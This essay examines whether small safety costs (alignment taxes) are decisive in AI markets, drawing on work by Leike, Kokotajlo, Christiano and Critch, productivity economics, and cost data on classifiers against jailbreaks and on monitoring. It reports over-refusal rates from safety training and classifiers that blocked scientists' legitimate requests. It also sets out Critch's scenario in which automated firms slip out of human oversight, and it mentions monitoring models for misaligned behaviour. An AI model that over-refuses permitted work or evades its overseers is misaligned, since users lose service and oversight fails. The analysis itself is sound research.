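# When thin competitive margins make a small safety cost decisive for AI developers

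## The claim that a few percent decides, and the terms needed to test it

A safety cost is the extra money, computing power, time or lost performance of a safer AI system compared with a less safe one. It is usually called the alignment tax, where alignment means the work of getting AI systems to do what people want. According to Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax*, the phrase first appeared in a 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, describes a range from no tax, where the safer system does everything the less safe one would and nobody has a reason to build the latter, to a maximum tax, where making the system safe destroys all of its usefulness.

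Many arguments about AI risk rest on the claim that a developer in a competitive market can't afford a safety cost of even a few percent, because customers will go to a rival that doesn't pay it. That would mean no company will voluntarily adopt a safety method unless it is almost free. But if the claim is wrong, developers can already afford some methods that people dismiss as too expensive.

### Leike's 10%

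In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, wrote that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. Suppose several companies start from equally capable language models, and one trains its model to be safer, which makes it slightly worse at translation. Customers who need translation now have a reason to switch to a competitor that skipped the extra training. Switching is especially easy for customers who use the model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another.

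The 10% is the extra computing power the safer model needs when answering to recover the performance it lost. Leike treated 10% more computing power as a 10% higher price, which holds only if computing power makes up the whole price. He also qualified his claim with "might", limited it to the long run, and assumed that no enforced standard binds every company. He did not estimate how many customers would leave.

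Besides the performance tax, the essay describes two others. A development tax is the effort and money spent making the model safer, such as researchers' time and pay for the people who rate its answers. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, was 5 to 20% of the cost of developing GPT-3. Most of this cost doesn't depend on the size of the model. A company pays for development once, however many customers it has, but pays for extra compute on every request. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between a raw trained model and one fit to release. It was about nine months for GPT-3 but had fallen to about three by the time Leike wrote, because OpenAI could reuse data and code.

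Leike's market example was DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with cautious safety measures that got in the way of some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer such measures, and more people used them. Leike added that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in several other ways. For example, Stable Diffusion was an open-weight model, meaning that anyone could download its trained parameters and run it, and this alone could explain much of the difference in adoption. The example is therefore consistent with the claim but only weak evidence for it.

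Some safety work makes a product better, and the claim doesn't apply to it. In OpenAI's evaluations, people on average preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter base GPT-3, although Leike noted that this comparison leaves out content restrictions. Rinehart (2026) argues more generally in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that the pressure to release new models has given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools.

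The arithmetic also changes when no customers are comparing prices. Suppose a company uses AI systems for its own alignment research, and the work would cost 1% of what the next model costs to develop. A tax of 1,000% would raise that to 11% of the model's development cost. Leike thought that a tenfold or even hundredfold cost could be acceptable for this kind of internal work.

### Performance, cost and date

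Whether a few percent matters depends on what the competition rewards. In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) distinguished three ways an AI system can match its rivals: it can do the job as well (performance), cost as little to build and run (cost), or be ready as soon (date). These categories don't correspond exactly to Leike's, because Leike's extra compute turns lost performance into a cost, and his development tax is also a cost in Kokotajlo's sense.

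Kokotajlo applied the distinction to some imagined futures, which he didn't present as the most likely. In a sprint, the first AI project past a certain level improves so fast that whoever runs it gains control of the future. A system twice as capable at half the price still loses if it takes 100 days longer to build. In a slow economic takeover, AI agents come to dominate the world economy over several decades. The designs with the best mix of performance and price prevail, and delay is mostly irrelevant. He also imagined powerful factions scheming against each other for almost a decade, each needing the most capable AI advisers and caring much less what they cost. A 5% rise in running costs would hardly matter in the sprint or to the factions, but it would matter for decades in the slow takeover.

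Kokotajlo concluded that if an AI system gains little by cutting ethical corners, which he thought plausible, the worry applies only when competition on cost and performance is extremely intense.

### Paying the cost or shrinking it

Christiano distinguished two remedies. Companies and governments can pay the cost by holding a system back until it is aligned, or researchers can reduce the cost until developers are willing to pay it, either by advancing algorithms that are easier to align or by making existing ones easier to align. The remedies help each other. In *Desiderata for AI alignment*, Christiano argued that no developer can use an uncompetitive method alone, that society will be able and willing to pay some cost, and that coordination gets harder as the cost rises. Shah (2019), in *Separating beneficial AI into competence, alignment, and coping with impacts*, accordingly read one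 category of policy work in Christiano's scheme as improving the ability to pay.

Developers have since tried both reducing safety costs and accepting them. Anthropic's first classifiers against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training) raised compute costs by 23.7%, and its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an increase of about 1% for their successor. OpenAI has accepted a larger cost. It estimates that monitoring its recent models takes compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored (inference is running a trained model to answer requests). The company attributes the cost to internal research and won't pass it on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that safety reasoning used up to 16% of total compute in some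 earlier launches. These percentages have different bases, so they can't be ranked, but they give an idea of the range.

The running example is a safeguard that adds 5% to inference compute, which is well within that range. The safeguard is a small second model that reads every answer before the customer sees it. I assume that it doesn't affect the quality of the answers or delay the launch.

Leike, Kokotajlo and Christiano had all set out these ideas by the end of 2022, when Leike's examples were GPT-3 and DALL·E 2. We can now test the ideas against how the market has developed since. Some people still hold the premise about switching. Dubach wrote in *AI Models Are the New Rebar* (2026) that for the vast majority of requests the model is interchangeable and the customer buys on price, with custom fine-tuned models as the main exception.

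### What "decisive" can mean

A safety cost is decisive when it causes a developer to drop the safety method, or to keep it and lose its place in the market. People who call a small cost decisive can mean quite different events, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

The simplest possibility is that customers switch to a rival because the safeguard raises the price by a few percent or makes the model refuse too often. Showing this requires sales or usage records from before and after a seller changed its price or quality while its rivals kept theirs the same. The DALL·E 2 story is weak evidence of this kind because so much else differed.

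A developer can also give up the method because it fears losing customers, before any have had a chance to react. Sales figures can't settle such a case because the feared loss never happens, so the evidence has to come from internal decisions and the reasons people gave at the time. Even a mistaken fear can lead a developer to drop the method. According to *Pop culture alignment research and taxes*, the danger of a faster rival and the chance that precautions will prove unnecessary are both more salient before a launch than the benefit of precautions.

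The belief that a competitor will do the work anyway also makes a developer less likely to refuse it. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) describes how Anthropic refused to allow its models in autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the US Defense Department cut its use of them. Hours later OpenAI, which says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Another developer could conclude that refusing loses business and prevents little.

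A small safety cost could also be decisive by slowly driving out the firm that bears it. The firm keeps the safeguard, earns a little less than its rivals each year, has less to spend on the next model, and eventually sells up or closes. Testing this requires years of evidence on market shares, closures and fundraising. Kokotajlo thought that, given enough time, minor differences in performance and cost would outweigh differences in luck. But the handicap has to last that long, and Anthropic's reduction of one from 23.7% to about 1% suggests that some won't.

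### Margins, elasticities and contests

How much extra cost a seller can absorb depends on its margins. The gross margin is the share of the price left after the direct cost of serving the customer, before subtracting research, training and overheads. The operating margin is the share of revenue left after all running costs, including research and training. Two hypothetical companies each charge $10 for a batch of requests, with compute as their only direct cost, and both add the 5% safeguard.

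| Per $10 batch | Wide-margin company | Thin-margin company |
|---|---|---|
| Compute before the safeguard | $5.00 | $9.50 |
| Extra compute for the safeguard | $0.25 | $0.475 |
| Gross margin, before and after | 50% → 47.5% | 5% → 0.25% |
| Research, training and overheads | $4.00 | $0.30 |
| Operating margin, before and after | 10% → 7.5% | 2% → −2.75% |

The wide-margin company loses a quarter of its operating profit but can continue without changing its price, while the thin-margin company now loses money on every batch.

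Suppose the companies raise their prices instead. Own-price elasticity is the percentage of sales one firm loses when it alone raises its price by 1%. If it is 2 for the wide-margin company, adding 25 cents to the price, a 2.5% rise, loses the company 5% of its sales. Market elasticity is the percentage fall in total sales when every firm raises its price by 1%. It is usually much smaller, because customers can't switch to a cheaper competitor. If it is 0.5, the same 2.5% rise by every firm reduces total sales by 1.25%. This is why Leike made an exception for universal standards, under which the company pays just as much for the safeguard but its customers gain nothing by switching.

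The thin-margin company probably sells a commoditized product, one so similar to its rivals' that buyers choose on price alone. An open-weight model that a dozen firms offer nearly fits this description. With an own-price elasticity of 20, the company would lose more than half of its sales if it raised its price by the 4.75% needed to cover the cost of the safeguard.

Differentiation, meaning differences between products that lead some buyers to prefer one even at a higher price, protects a seller from losing those buyers over a small price gap. A law firm that finds one model worth $1 a batch more than the next best for reading contracts won't switch to save 25 cents a batch, though a customer who values the difference at 10 cents has a reason to.

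Even that customer may stay because of the switching cost, which is whatever a customer loses in money, time or quality by changing supplier. Someone who spends $100,000 a year on a model pays $2,500 more after a 2.5% rise. If rewriting and retesting the instructions for a new model takes $8,000 worth of engineers' time, the move takes more than three years to pay for itself. For a customer who spends $10 million a year, the rise is $250,000, and moving pays for itself within the year even if the work costs ten times as much. Multihoming, or using several suppliers' models at the same time, removes most of the obstacle because the connections already exist. Fortune (2026) advised companies to adopt a version of this by default, sending the hardest work to the most capable models and routing cost-sensitive tasks separately.

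So far a slightly worse offer has meant somewhat lower sales. In a contest, meaning competition for a prize that goes wholly or mostly to whoever comes first, a small handicap can decide the outcome or have no effect on it. Suppose one developer needs 12 months to build a system worth $10 billion to the first company that has it, and its nearest rival needs 14. Safety testing that adds one month leaves the developer in front, but testing that adds three months makes it lose. The 5% safeguard affects such a race only indirectly, by using chips that could have gone to research.

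### Questions for judging a case

Someone who has to judge a real case can take the questions in this order, since each answer feeds into the ones after it.

1. How large a price rise, loss of quality or delay does the safety cost amount to? For the 5% safeguard this depends first on compute's share of the price.
2. Do rivals bear the cost too? If they do, market elasticity applies instead of own-price elasticity.
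3. Will the company absorb the cost or pass it on, and what do its gross and operating margins allow?
4. If customers do face a higher price or a weaker product, how many of them leave? Switching costs, multihoming and differentiation all bear on this, and so does any purchasing rule that turns a small gap into an exclusion.
5. Is the competition a contest, and if so, is the company's lead longer than the delay?
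6. How long can the company live with the loss that remains, given its investors' patience and the chance that its engineers will shrink the cost?
7. What do the people who run the company believe about all of this? They will keep or drop the safeguard on the strength of those beliefs, even where the beliefs are wrong.

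## Why some argue that any cost at all loses, and what critics answer

Leike thought that a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in the long run. Some writers go further and argue that, given enough time, any cost at all is prohibitive. The argument has four steps:

1. Some competitors give up part of what they could have spent on growth in order to keep something they value, such as safety. Others give up nothing.
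2. Those that give something up grow more slowly.
3. A competitor that always grows more slowly than its rivals ends up with a share close to zero.
4. So every value that costs anything to keep will disappear, unless something makes all the competitors keep it.

If this argument is right, competition will eventually eliminate the 5% safeguard, and it would eliminate a 0.1% safeguard too. It would also mean that Anthropic only delayed the loss of its classifiers by making them cheaper to run.

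### Rats, garment makers and automated companies

*Meditations on Moloch* (2014), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, is probably the best-known version of the argument. Alexander imagines rats arriving on an island full of food, where they have time to make art. They multiply until there are ten thousand, the most the island can feed, and from then on some rats in each generation die. One group gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and slightly fewer of its members die. Eventually no rat makes art, and any group that takes it up again dies out. A garment manufacturer in a cutthroat industry is in a similar position. He might like to pay his workers more, but he would have to raise his prices and would lose business to cheaper rivals, many of whom might also like to pay more.

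The artists start losing only once the island is full. Alexander lists spare resources as one of four things that hold this process back. The others are physical limits, coordination through laws or customs, and the fact that companies often have to please people to win. A coffee plantation can't let its quality fall too far, because customers would stop buying, though it could still use a toxic pesticide that they don't know about. Alexander expected technology to weaken most of these restraints. While they last, a competitor can keep doing some things that don't help it compete. The market for AI models is still growing quickly, so it looks more like the island before it filled up.

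One reply, *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, objects that Alexander seems to assume people are 100% selfish, and argues that the outlook improves if they are only 95% selfish. This helps in cases where people could escape a bad situation if they agreed to do so. It doesn't by itself answer step 3, because the rats who love art lose out no matter how many there are at the start.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch told a similar story about companies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Firms adopt software that automates management, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated firms increasingly trade with each other, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that they do any harm, and regulators can't follow what they do.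 By the time people are sure that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, people depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and oxygen.

Critch told the story three times with different details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate to keep up, and countries that regulate the companies strictly must relax their rules or lose importance. The ending is always the same, because the pressure to produce more doesn't depend on which company or country takes each step. Critch concluded that fixing or shutting down one company's AI might not prevent the outcome, and that reducing the competitive pressure was probably necessary too. The stories illustrate how the pressure could work but aren't evidence of how strong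 it is, and they assume that a company loses something substantial by keeping people in control.

### Safety that customers will pay for

Step 1 assumes that a company has to choose between safety and growth. Allan Dafoe, who studies AI governance, argued that intense competition puts any human value that conflicts with competitive performance at risk, in the same way as safety. He suggested that global competition may already be eroding privacy, relative equality and markets without monopolies.

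A critic answered that competition often makes products safer. People pay more for safer cars and baby products, and companies advertise them on that basis. When someone else pointed out that carmakers took decades to make seat belts standard, the critic replied that buyers hadn't wanted them and that only 2% of Ford's customers had paid $27 for the option. The critic still expected competition to make AI less safe, but for a different reason. An unsafe AI system endangers people who neither built it nor bought it. The critic thought AI safety wouldn't be a big problem if such a system endangered only its developer and customers.

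Dafoe replied that he had meant the safety of the developer, and perhaps of the world, rather than of customers. He suggested defining safety as whatever remains after removing everything that also improves performance. Competition leads companies to work on what helps them win and neglect the remainder. He also disagreed that the problem requires harm to outsiders. A developer can rationally accept more risk to itself to keep up in a close contest, as models of races to be first show.

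Dafoe's definition makes step 1 true, but only by narrowing what counts as safety. Suppose the 5% safeguard blocks enough embarrassing answers that customers would pay for three of the five percentage points. Only the other two points are a safety cost in Dafoe's sense. Anyone applying the argument to a real safeguard therefore has to estimate this remainder, because the safeguard's total cost is only an upper limit. The definition also means that examples of safety work that sells, such as InstructGPT, can't refute the argument, since they only show that some of the work was never at risk from competition.

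### A one-off loss and a lower growth rate

The argument depends most on the move from step 2 to step 3. A safety cost can shrink a company by a fixed proportion or slow its growth every year, and only slower growth leads to a share close to zero.

If two companies have the same number of chips and one uses the 5% safeguard, that company can answer only about 95% as many requests as its rival (1 ÷ 1.05). If both then double in size every year, the safer company will still be about 95% as large as its rival after 5 years, or after 20.

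Now suppose that both companies pay for their growth entirely out of profit, and that the rival doubles in size every year. If a safeguard takes 3% of the safer company's profit, that company grows by 97% a year instead of 100%. Each year its size relative to the rival is multiplied by 1.97 ÷ 2, or 0.985. It is 93% as large as the rival after 5 years and 74% as large after 20. It takes about 46 years to fall to half the rival's size, and by then the rival would be about 70 trillion times its original size. No market could grow that much, so the process would stop long before the safer company became insignificant.

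| Effect of the safeguard | Size relative to rival after 5 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| One-off loss of 5%, then equal growth of 100% a year | 95% | 95% |
| Growth of 97% a year against 100% | 93% | 74% |
| Growth of 75% a year against 100% | 51% | 7% |

The last row shows when the argument does work. In the earlier example, the wide-margin company lost a quarter of its operating profit to the 5% safeguard. If that profit were its only money for growth, its growth would also fall by a quarter, and after 20 years it would have almost disappeared from the market. So a small cost can do great damage if the company earns little profit and has no other way to fund growth. A company that can raise money from investors, or pass the cost on to customers who stay, isn't in this position.

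How far the safer company falls behind also depends on how much growth takes place while the safeguard reduces its profit. If the rival grew by only 10% a year and the safeguard again took 3% of profit, the safer company would grow by 9.7% a year and would still be 95% as large as its rival after 20 years. Two decades of slow growth can therefore do less harm than a few years of very fast growth.

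The handicap also has to last for the gap to keep widening. If engineers made the safeguard free after two years, the company growing by 97% a year would be 97% as large as its rival at that point and would stay at that ratio, so the loss would be one-off.

### Christiano and Critch on the early advantage

After Critch posted the production web stories in March 2021, Christiano challenged them in the comments with an argument about growth rates. In his example, people save and invest 99% of their income on average, while someone who wants to spend a little more on living well saves 95%. Christiano estimated that once the economy had grown 10,000-fold, this person's share would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to the share of income saved, the fall is only about 31%, which strengthens his argument. He thought keeping people safe and maintaining their quality of life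 would take only a small part of the world's income.

Christiano believed that preserving human values would sacrifice very little efficiency, even over cosmological time. He pointed to a thought experiment about two civilizations spreading through space. One wants only to spread as fast as possible, while the other wants to fill the universe with happy lives. The second can send out nearly identical probes that also carry instructions to start creating those lives once the expansion is over. The extra instructions might slow the probes by one part in a trillion, which would put them a hundredth of a light-year behind after 10 billion light-years. Random events on the way would matter more. The expansion of the universe also puts distant galaxies out of reach, so the race ends long before this handicap could become overwhelming, as it eventually would if unclaimed resources went on forever.

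Step 3 therefore holds for a race that never ends, but most races end. The thought experiment is also less helpful for AI safety because the second civilization puts off nearly everything it values until the race is over, while a developer can't postpone a safeguard if the danger arises during the race.

Critch agreed that the long-run cost of supporting humans is tiny. He disagreed about the early period, when several powerful groups are competing with new AI systems and those that care only about power could quickly pull ahead. In his example, a company's board regularly meets its automated chief executive to correct its decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without them. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to agree. Here the safety cost is a delay to many decisions. If the system can close a deal in a minute and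 the board takes a week to review it, the cost is far more than a few percent.

Christiano answered that a system that drifts away from what its owners want whenever they stop checking is misaligned, so the story is about a failure to solve the technical problem. He argued that a system that really wanted to benefit its shareholders could negotiate just as fast, make just as much money and then give it to them. He asked Critch where the early advantage of ignoring human values would come from.

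Critch imagined two rival cultures, both trying to preserve human values. A group within one culture starts to put efficient business practices first, in ways too subtle to alarm regulators. That culture becomes more productive, and the other copies the group to keep up. Christiano could see why copying would help once the group was ahead, but not how the group got ahead of people who cared about human welfare and invested just as much. He offered one possible reason, which he credited to the computer engineer Wei Dai, that groups whose members all want the same thing may cooperate better. Critch thought this was an important part of the explanation. Christiano doubted that it applied, because the companies in the production web compete with each other for profit, and a company that freely shared its discoveries would fall behind.

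The thread ended without agreement, and Critch never estimated the size of the early advantage. He also didn't treat the outcome as certain. He gave at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would keep loosening their control over AI this century until it caused human extinction, which is a serious risk but a much weaker claim than step 4. Another participant thought governments would probably step in. By that person's figures, the United States and its main allies produced over $40 trillion of a world economy of about $130 trillion, and China over $14 trillion. The participant argued that a group this small could realistically make a deal, and that its members could accept a large safety cost and still stay ahead of everyone smaller. The same participant accepted that someone might still get ahead by releasing unsafe AI without that cost.

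Much of the disagreement is about what kind of safety cost to expect. The 5% safeguard is close to Christiano's case, provided it doesn't wipe out the company's profit. Requiring a person to approve every decision is closer to Critch's case, and its cost would rise as AI systems got faster.

### Whether real markets are that efficient

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, objected in March 2023 that the idea that even a small cost is intolerable assumes an efficient market, in which customers and investors punish every slight disadvantage. He expected the AI market to be very inefficient because a few fairly conservative technology giants would dominate it. As evidence of slack, he noted that OpenAI had almost certainly held GPT-4 for many months before partially releasing it in Microsoft's Bing, and that Google had many unreleased language models. He predicted that the race between Google and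 the partnership of Microsoft and OpenAI would soon settle into a cosy, slow oligopoly, in which a few large sellers don't compete very hard.

The prediction was wrong at least about prices, since developers were still cutting them to win customers in 2026. But Millidge's objection doesn't depend on the prediction. Sellers can compete hard on price while their costs differ by much more than a few percent, and OpenAI was willing to pay for expensive monitoring in the same market. Industries where economists have measured inefficiency can help show how much of it survives competition.

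Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, surveyed research on how much businesses produce from the same inputs. Within each narrowly defined US manufacturing industry, he compared the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity with the one at the 10th. On average, the more productive plant made 1.92 times as much from the same measured labor, capital and materials. Syverson (2012), in *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences*, gives saw blade manufacturing as an example of how narrow these industries are. Other economists found average ratios of more than 5 to 1 in China and India.

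The US figure means the plant at the 10th percentile needs 92% more inputs to make the same output and is still in business. For the wide-margin company in the earlier example, the 5% safeguard raises total costs, including research and overheads, by less than 3%.

The handicap from poor management is closer in size to a typical safety cost. Syverson describes a survey in which economists Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen scored over 700 medium-sized firms in the United States, Britain, France and Germany on 18 management practices. A score three-quarters of the way up the ranking was associated with productivity 3.2 to 7.5% higher than a score a quarter of the way up. Many firms therefore survive with a handicap about as large as a safety cost and get nothing in return for it. However, firms facing more competition tended to be better managed, so competition does exert some pressure on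 differences of this size.

Competition also removes some firms altogether. In almost every country, period and industry that economists have studied, more productive businesses were likelier to survive. Syverson uses a simple model to explain how this can be true while large differences remain. A firm's profit is

profit = R(A, L, D) − wL − f

where R is revenue, A is the firm's productivity, L is the labor it employs, D stands for conditions in the industry (including its rivals' productivity), w is the wage and f is a fixed cost. Firms pay to enter the industry before they know how productive they will be. Profit rises with productivity, so there is some level of A below which a firm can't cover its costs. Firms below this level leave, and all those above it can stay, including many that are far less productive than the best.

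The best firm doesn't take over the whole market because its growth is limited. Its costs may rise as it grows, or it may have to keep cutting its price to attract customers who prefer other products. Step 3 leaves out these limits.

In this model, a safeguard that slightly lowers a firm's productivity drives it out of the market only if the firm was already close to the cutoff. The thin-margin company in the earlier example was that close, since the 5% safeguard turned its profit into a loss. A firm well above the cutoff becomes a little smaller and less profitable but survives. Even a firm close to the cutoff might survive if all its rivals had to adopt the safeguard too, because the market price would rise.

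Productivity gaps also tend to shrink over time. The studies in Syverson's survey found that a producer keeps roughly 60 to 80% of its advantage or disadvantage from one year to the next. At that rate, 8 to 33% of the original gap would be left after five years. These figures describe ordinary differences between businesses, and a company that deliberately keeps a costly safeguard might not catch up so quickly. Still, few real handicaps seem to be as permanent as step 3 requires.

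A firm's survival depends on demand for its products as well as on its costs. Most studies measure output by revenue, so a factory can look productive because it makes a lot or because it charges high prices. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency* (2008), separated the two by studying industries with data on both quantities and prices. Firms that were physically more efficient tended to charge less, so measuring productivity by revenue hid part of their advantage. Earlier research had mixed up the effects of efficiency and demand, and had understated how much each mattered for survival.

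This finding supports both sides. A developer whose customers particularly like its model can survive with higher costs, because survival depends on profit, not efficiency alone. But efficiency matters more for survival than the earlier studies suggested, so a developer without such customers has less protection than the wide spread in productivity might imply.

The evidence from factories probably understates the competitive pressure on some AI companies. A saw blade maker may keep nearby customers because shipping from elsewhere is expensive, whereas a company selling access to a model can serve customers almost anywhere over the internet. When several companies offer the same open-weight model, they can't rely on customers preferring their version either, and a 5% difference in compute costs could push one of them below the cutoff. A developer with a model that nobody else sells can absorb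 a larger cost difference.

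## Converting a safety cost into price, quality or delay

Developers usually report a safety cost as a percentage, often of a quantity that customers don't see. Customers compare prices and the quality of answers, and competitors in a race compare release dates. Judging whether a safety cost matters therefore requires converting the percentage into a higher price, worse answers or a later release.

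### From compute to price

If inference makes up 60% of the price, a safeguard that adds 5% to inference compute adds 3% to the price:

price rise = compute's share of the price × extra compute

Suppose a batch of requests sells for $10 and needs $6 of compute, and a safeguard adds 30 cents to the cost. If the company passes on only that extra cost, the new price is $10.30. The company still earns $4 on the batch, but its gross margin falls from 40% to 38.8%. To keep a 40% margin, it has to charge $10.50, a 5% rise.

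Wrongly refused requests also cost the customer money. Suppose each request costs 1 cent, and an employee spends $1 worth of time on every harmless request that the safeguard refuses. If it refuses one harmless request in 2,000, the refusals add 0.05 cents to the average cost of a request, or 5% of the price, which is more than the compute adds. The cost is close to zero for a customer who can just rephrase the question.

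### What current safeguards cost to run

Some of the cheapest checks reuse work that the model has already done. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one such check, in which Anthropic's model Claude is instructed after each response to judge whether the conversation was harmful. The results of processing the conversation are still in memory, so the check only has to process a short instruction and generate a few words. On the model Claude Fable 5, it caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Because the check comes after the response, a false alarm takes some reviewing time but doesn't deny the customer an answer. It also means the check can't replace a safeguard like the one in the running example, which reads each answer before the customer does.

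Anthropic's classifiers against jailbreaks run in real time. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the current design, which starts with a probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity that takes almost no extra compute. The probe screened every exchange in a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sent about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier that uses more compute. The whole system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal.

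The paper's 3.5% figure for the system's compute overhead is a percentage of the previous classifiers' compute, not the model's. If the previous classifiers added 23.7% to the model's compute, the new ones add about 0.8%, which fits Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. Most of this overhead comes from the separate classifier, which uses about the same amount of compute whichever model it protects. For a model that needs a fifth as much compute to run, the overhead would be closer to 5%.

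The 23.7% comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which tested a system with one classifier for prompts and another for answers. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, this system refused about 19 more than it would have without the classifiers, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. An earlier prototype, which Anthropic had tuned to resist attacks almost regardless of side effects, refused about 44% of traffic. A safeguard's refusal rate therefore depends heavily on how cautious the developer chooses to be.

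Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. However, Cunningham and colleagues list a refusal rate of 0.073% for their own version of the older design, which would make the drop about a third. The reduction in compute is much clearer than the reduction in refusals.

Cheaper screening can also miss more. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running language models, points out that in a two-stage system the strong classifier checks only what the cheap one flags. In Anthropic's tests, though, the cheaper system was also harder to break, so the saving didn't reduce security there. Not every safeguard has become this cheap. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI monitors its Astra model for misaligned behavior whenever customers have it use tools, and acknowledges that this takes significant compute.

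### From lost quality to compute

Safety training can make a model's answers worse without making the model more expensive to run. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike expresses this loss as the extra inference compute needed to make up for it. One way to use that compute is best-of-n, which means generating n answers and keeping the best. If the safer model needs best-of-2 on every task to match the original, it uses twice as much compute, so the safety cost is 100%.

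Leike's other example was a model that needs best-of-4 on 10% of tasks. He multiplied 4 by 10% and got a cost of 40%. A reader pointed out that this counts the first answer to those tasks as an extra, although the original model had to produce one too. The safer model uses four units of compute on 10% of tasks and one unit on the other 90%, which comes to 130% of the original compute. The cost is therefore 30%:

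extra compute = share of tasks affected × (n − 1)

If compute makes up 60% of the price, the 30% increase in compute cost raises the price by 18%. By the same formula, the 5% safeguard adds as much compute as running best-of-2 on one task in 20.

The method works only if more compute can restore the score. Best-of-n requires a way to identify the best answer, which is easy when a program can test the answers and harder when they are essays. It also can't restore knowledge the model has lost completely.

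### How much quality safety training costs

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares several safety-training methods on the same reasoning models. It defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training, and counts any improvement as a tax of zero. The table gives average scores on five tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The paper's own method, also called SAVeR², adjusts each safety update so that it doesn't work against what the model is learning about reasoning.

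| Model size (parameters) | Before safety training | After the worst-scoring method | After SAVeR² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.94 | 43.45 | 47.39 |
| 7 billion | 65.50 | 59.95 | 64.82 |
| 14 billion | 73.35 | 64.36 | 73.84 |

The choice of method made a difference of more than nine points for the largest of these models. With SAVeR², the average score barely changed at any size. The small gains and losses in the last column don't mean much, because one of the five tests has only 30 questions. One more correct answer on that test raises the average by 0.67 points, which is more than the 14-billion-parameter model gained. That model's score for general knowledge fell by about three points, but gains on other tests outweighed the loss in the average. Sun and colleagues also trained a 671-billion-parameter model, whose score on the same knowledge test fell from 86.63 to 85.29.

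Reasoning scores also don't measure wrong refusals. The 7-billion-parameter model originally refused about 5% of harmless prompts that resembled dangerous ones. After SAVeR² training it refused 48%, and extra training on harmless examples only brought this down to 22%. These prompts are meant to be confusing, so the rates in ordinary use would be much lower. Still, a developer who looked only at the reasoning scores would conclude that the training had barely made the model worse.

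*Addition by Subtraction* (2026) reports similarly small changes from another method, tested on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. The changes ranged from a loss of 3.67 points to a gain of 3, both in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, except on a test of truthfulness, where all four models improved by 9 to 14 points. A customer who cares about one kind of task needs the score for that task, because the average can hide a loss.

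Larger losses seem to come partly from how developers train for safety. They often use example answers from people or other models, which teach the model to refuse dangerous requests but also to reason in a way that doesn't suit it. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes rewriting the examples to match the model's own style. This improved average reasoning accuracy over ordinary training by 30.2% for one set of examples and 21.2% for another.

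Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, found another cause. They compared a model's usual responses to harmful requests with what it would write if instructed to be careful. The two differed most in the first 10 tokens (words or pieces of words), where the model starts to comply or refuse. Ordinary training gives every token equal weight, so it also changes parts of the answer that have little to do with refusing. They instead had the model write its own answers and corrected each token toward what the careful version would have written. This gave a better balance of safety and reasoning than the other methods they tested, especially for small models.

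A large loss measured with one training method is therefore weak evidence that safety itself requires such a loss. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluating AI safety, similarly recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss is unavoidable.

### When a safeguard blocks a whole use

Leike's method fails when a safeguard blocks a whole kind of request, because it blocks the second attempt too. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that screened requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but scientists ran into them far more often.

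*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article by DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's overall score barely changed when the testing company Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, falling from 75.14% to 74.92%. Its score on a test of graduate-level science fell much further, from 93.18% to 55.56%. The safety cost looks negligible in the overall score, but a chemist whose question is refused gets no use from the product.

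The higher scores come from letting an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer the requests that Fable 5 refused. Customers can do this too, in which case they lose the difference in quality between the two models. On a test of long tasks called Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on the tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. The two groups contained different tasks, so the safeguard may not account for the whole difference.

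For a safeguard like this, the average cost across all customers is misleading. It is better to estimate the cost for each group of customers and then work out how much of the company's revenue comes from the groups that lose most.

### From compute to delay

In a race, the useful measure is how many days a safety cost puts a developer behind. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so a developer with less compute can catch up to a given level by waiting for better methods. If the compute needed falls by the same factor every year,

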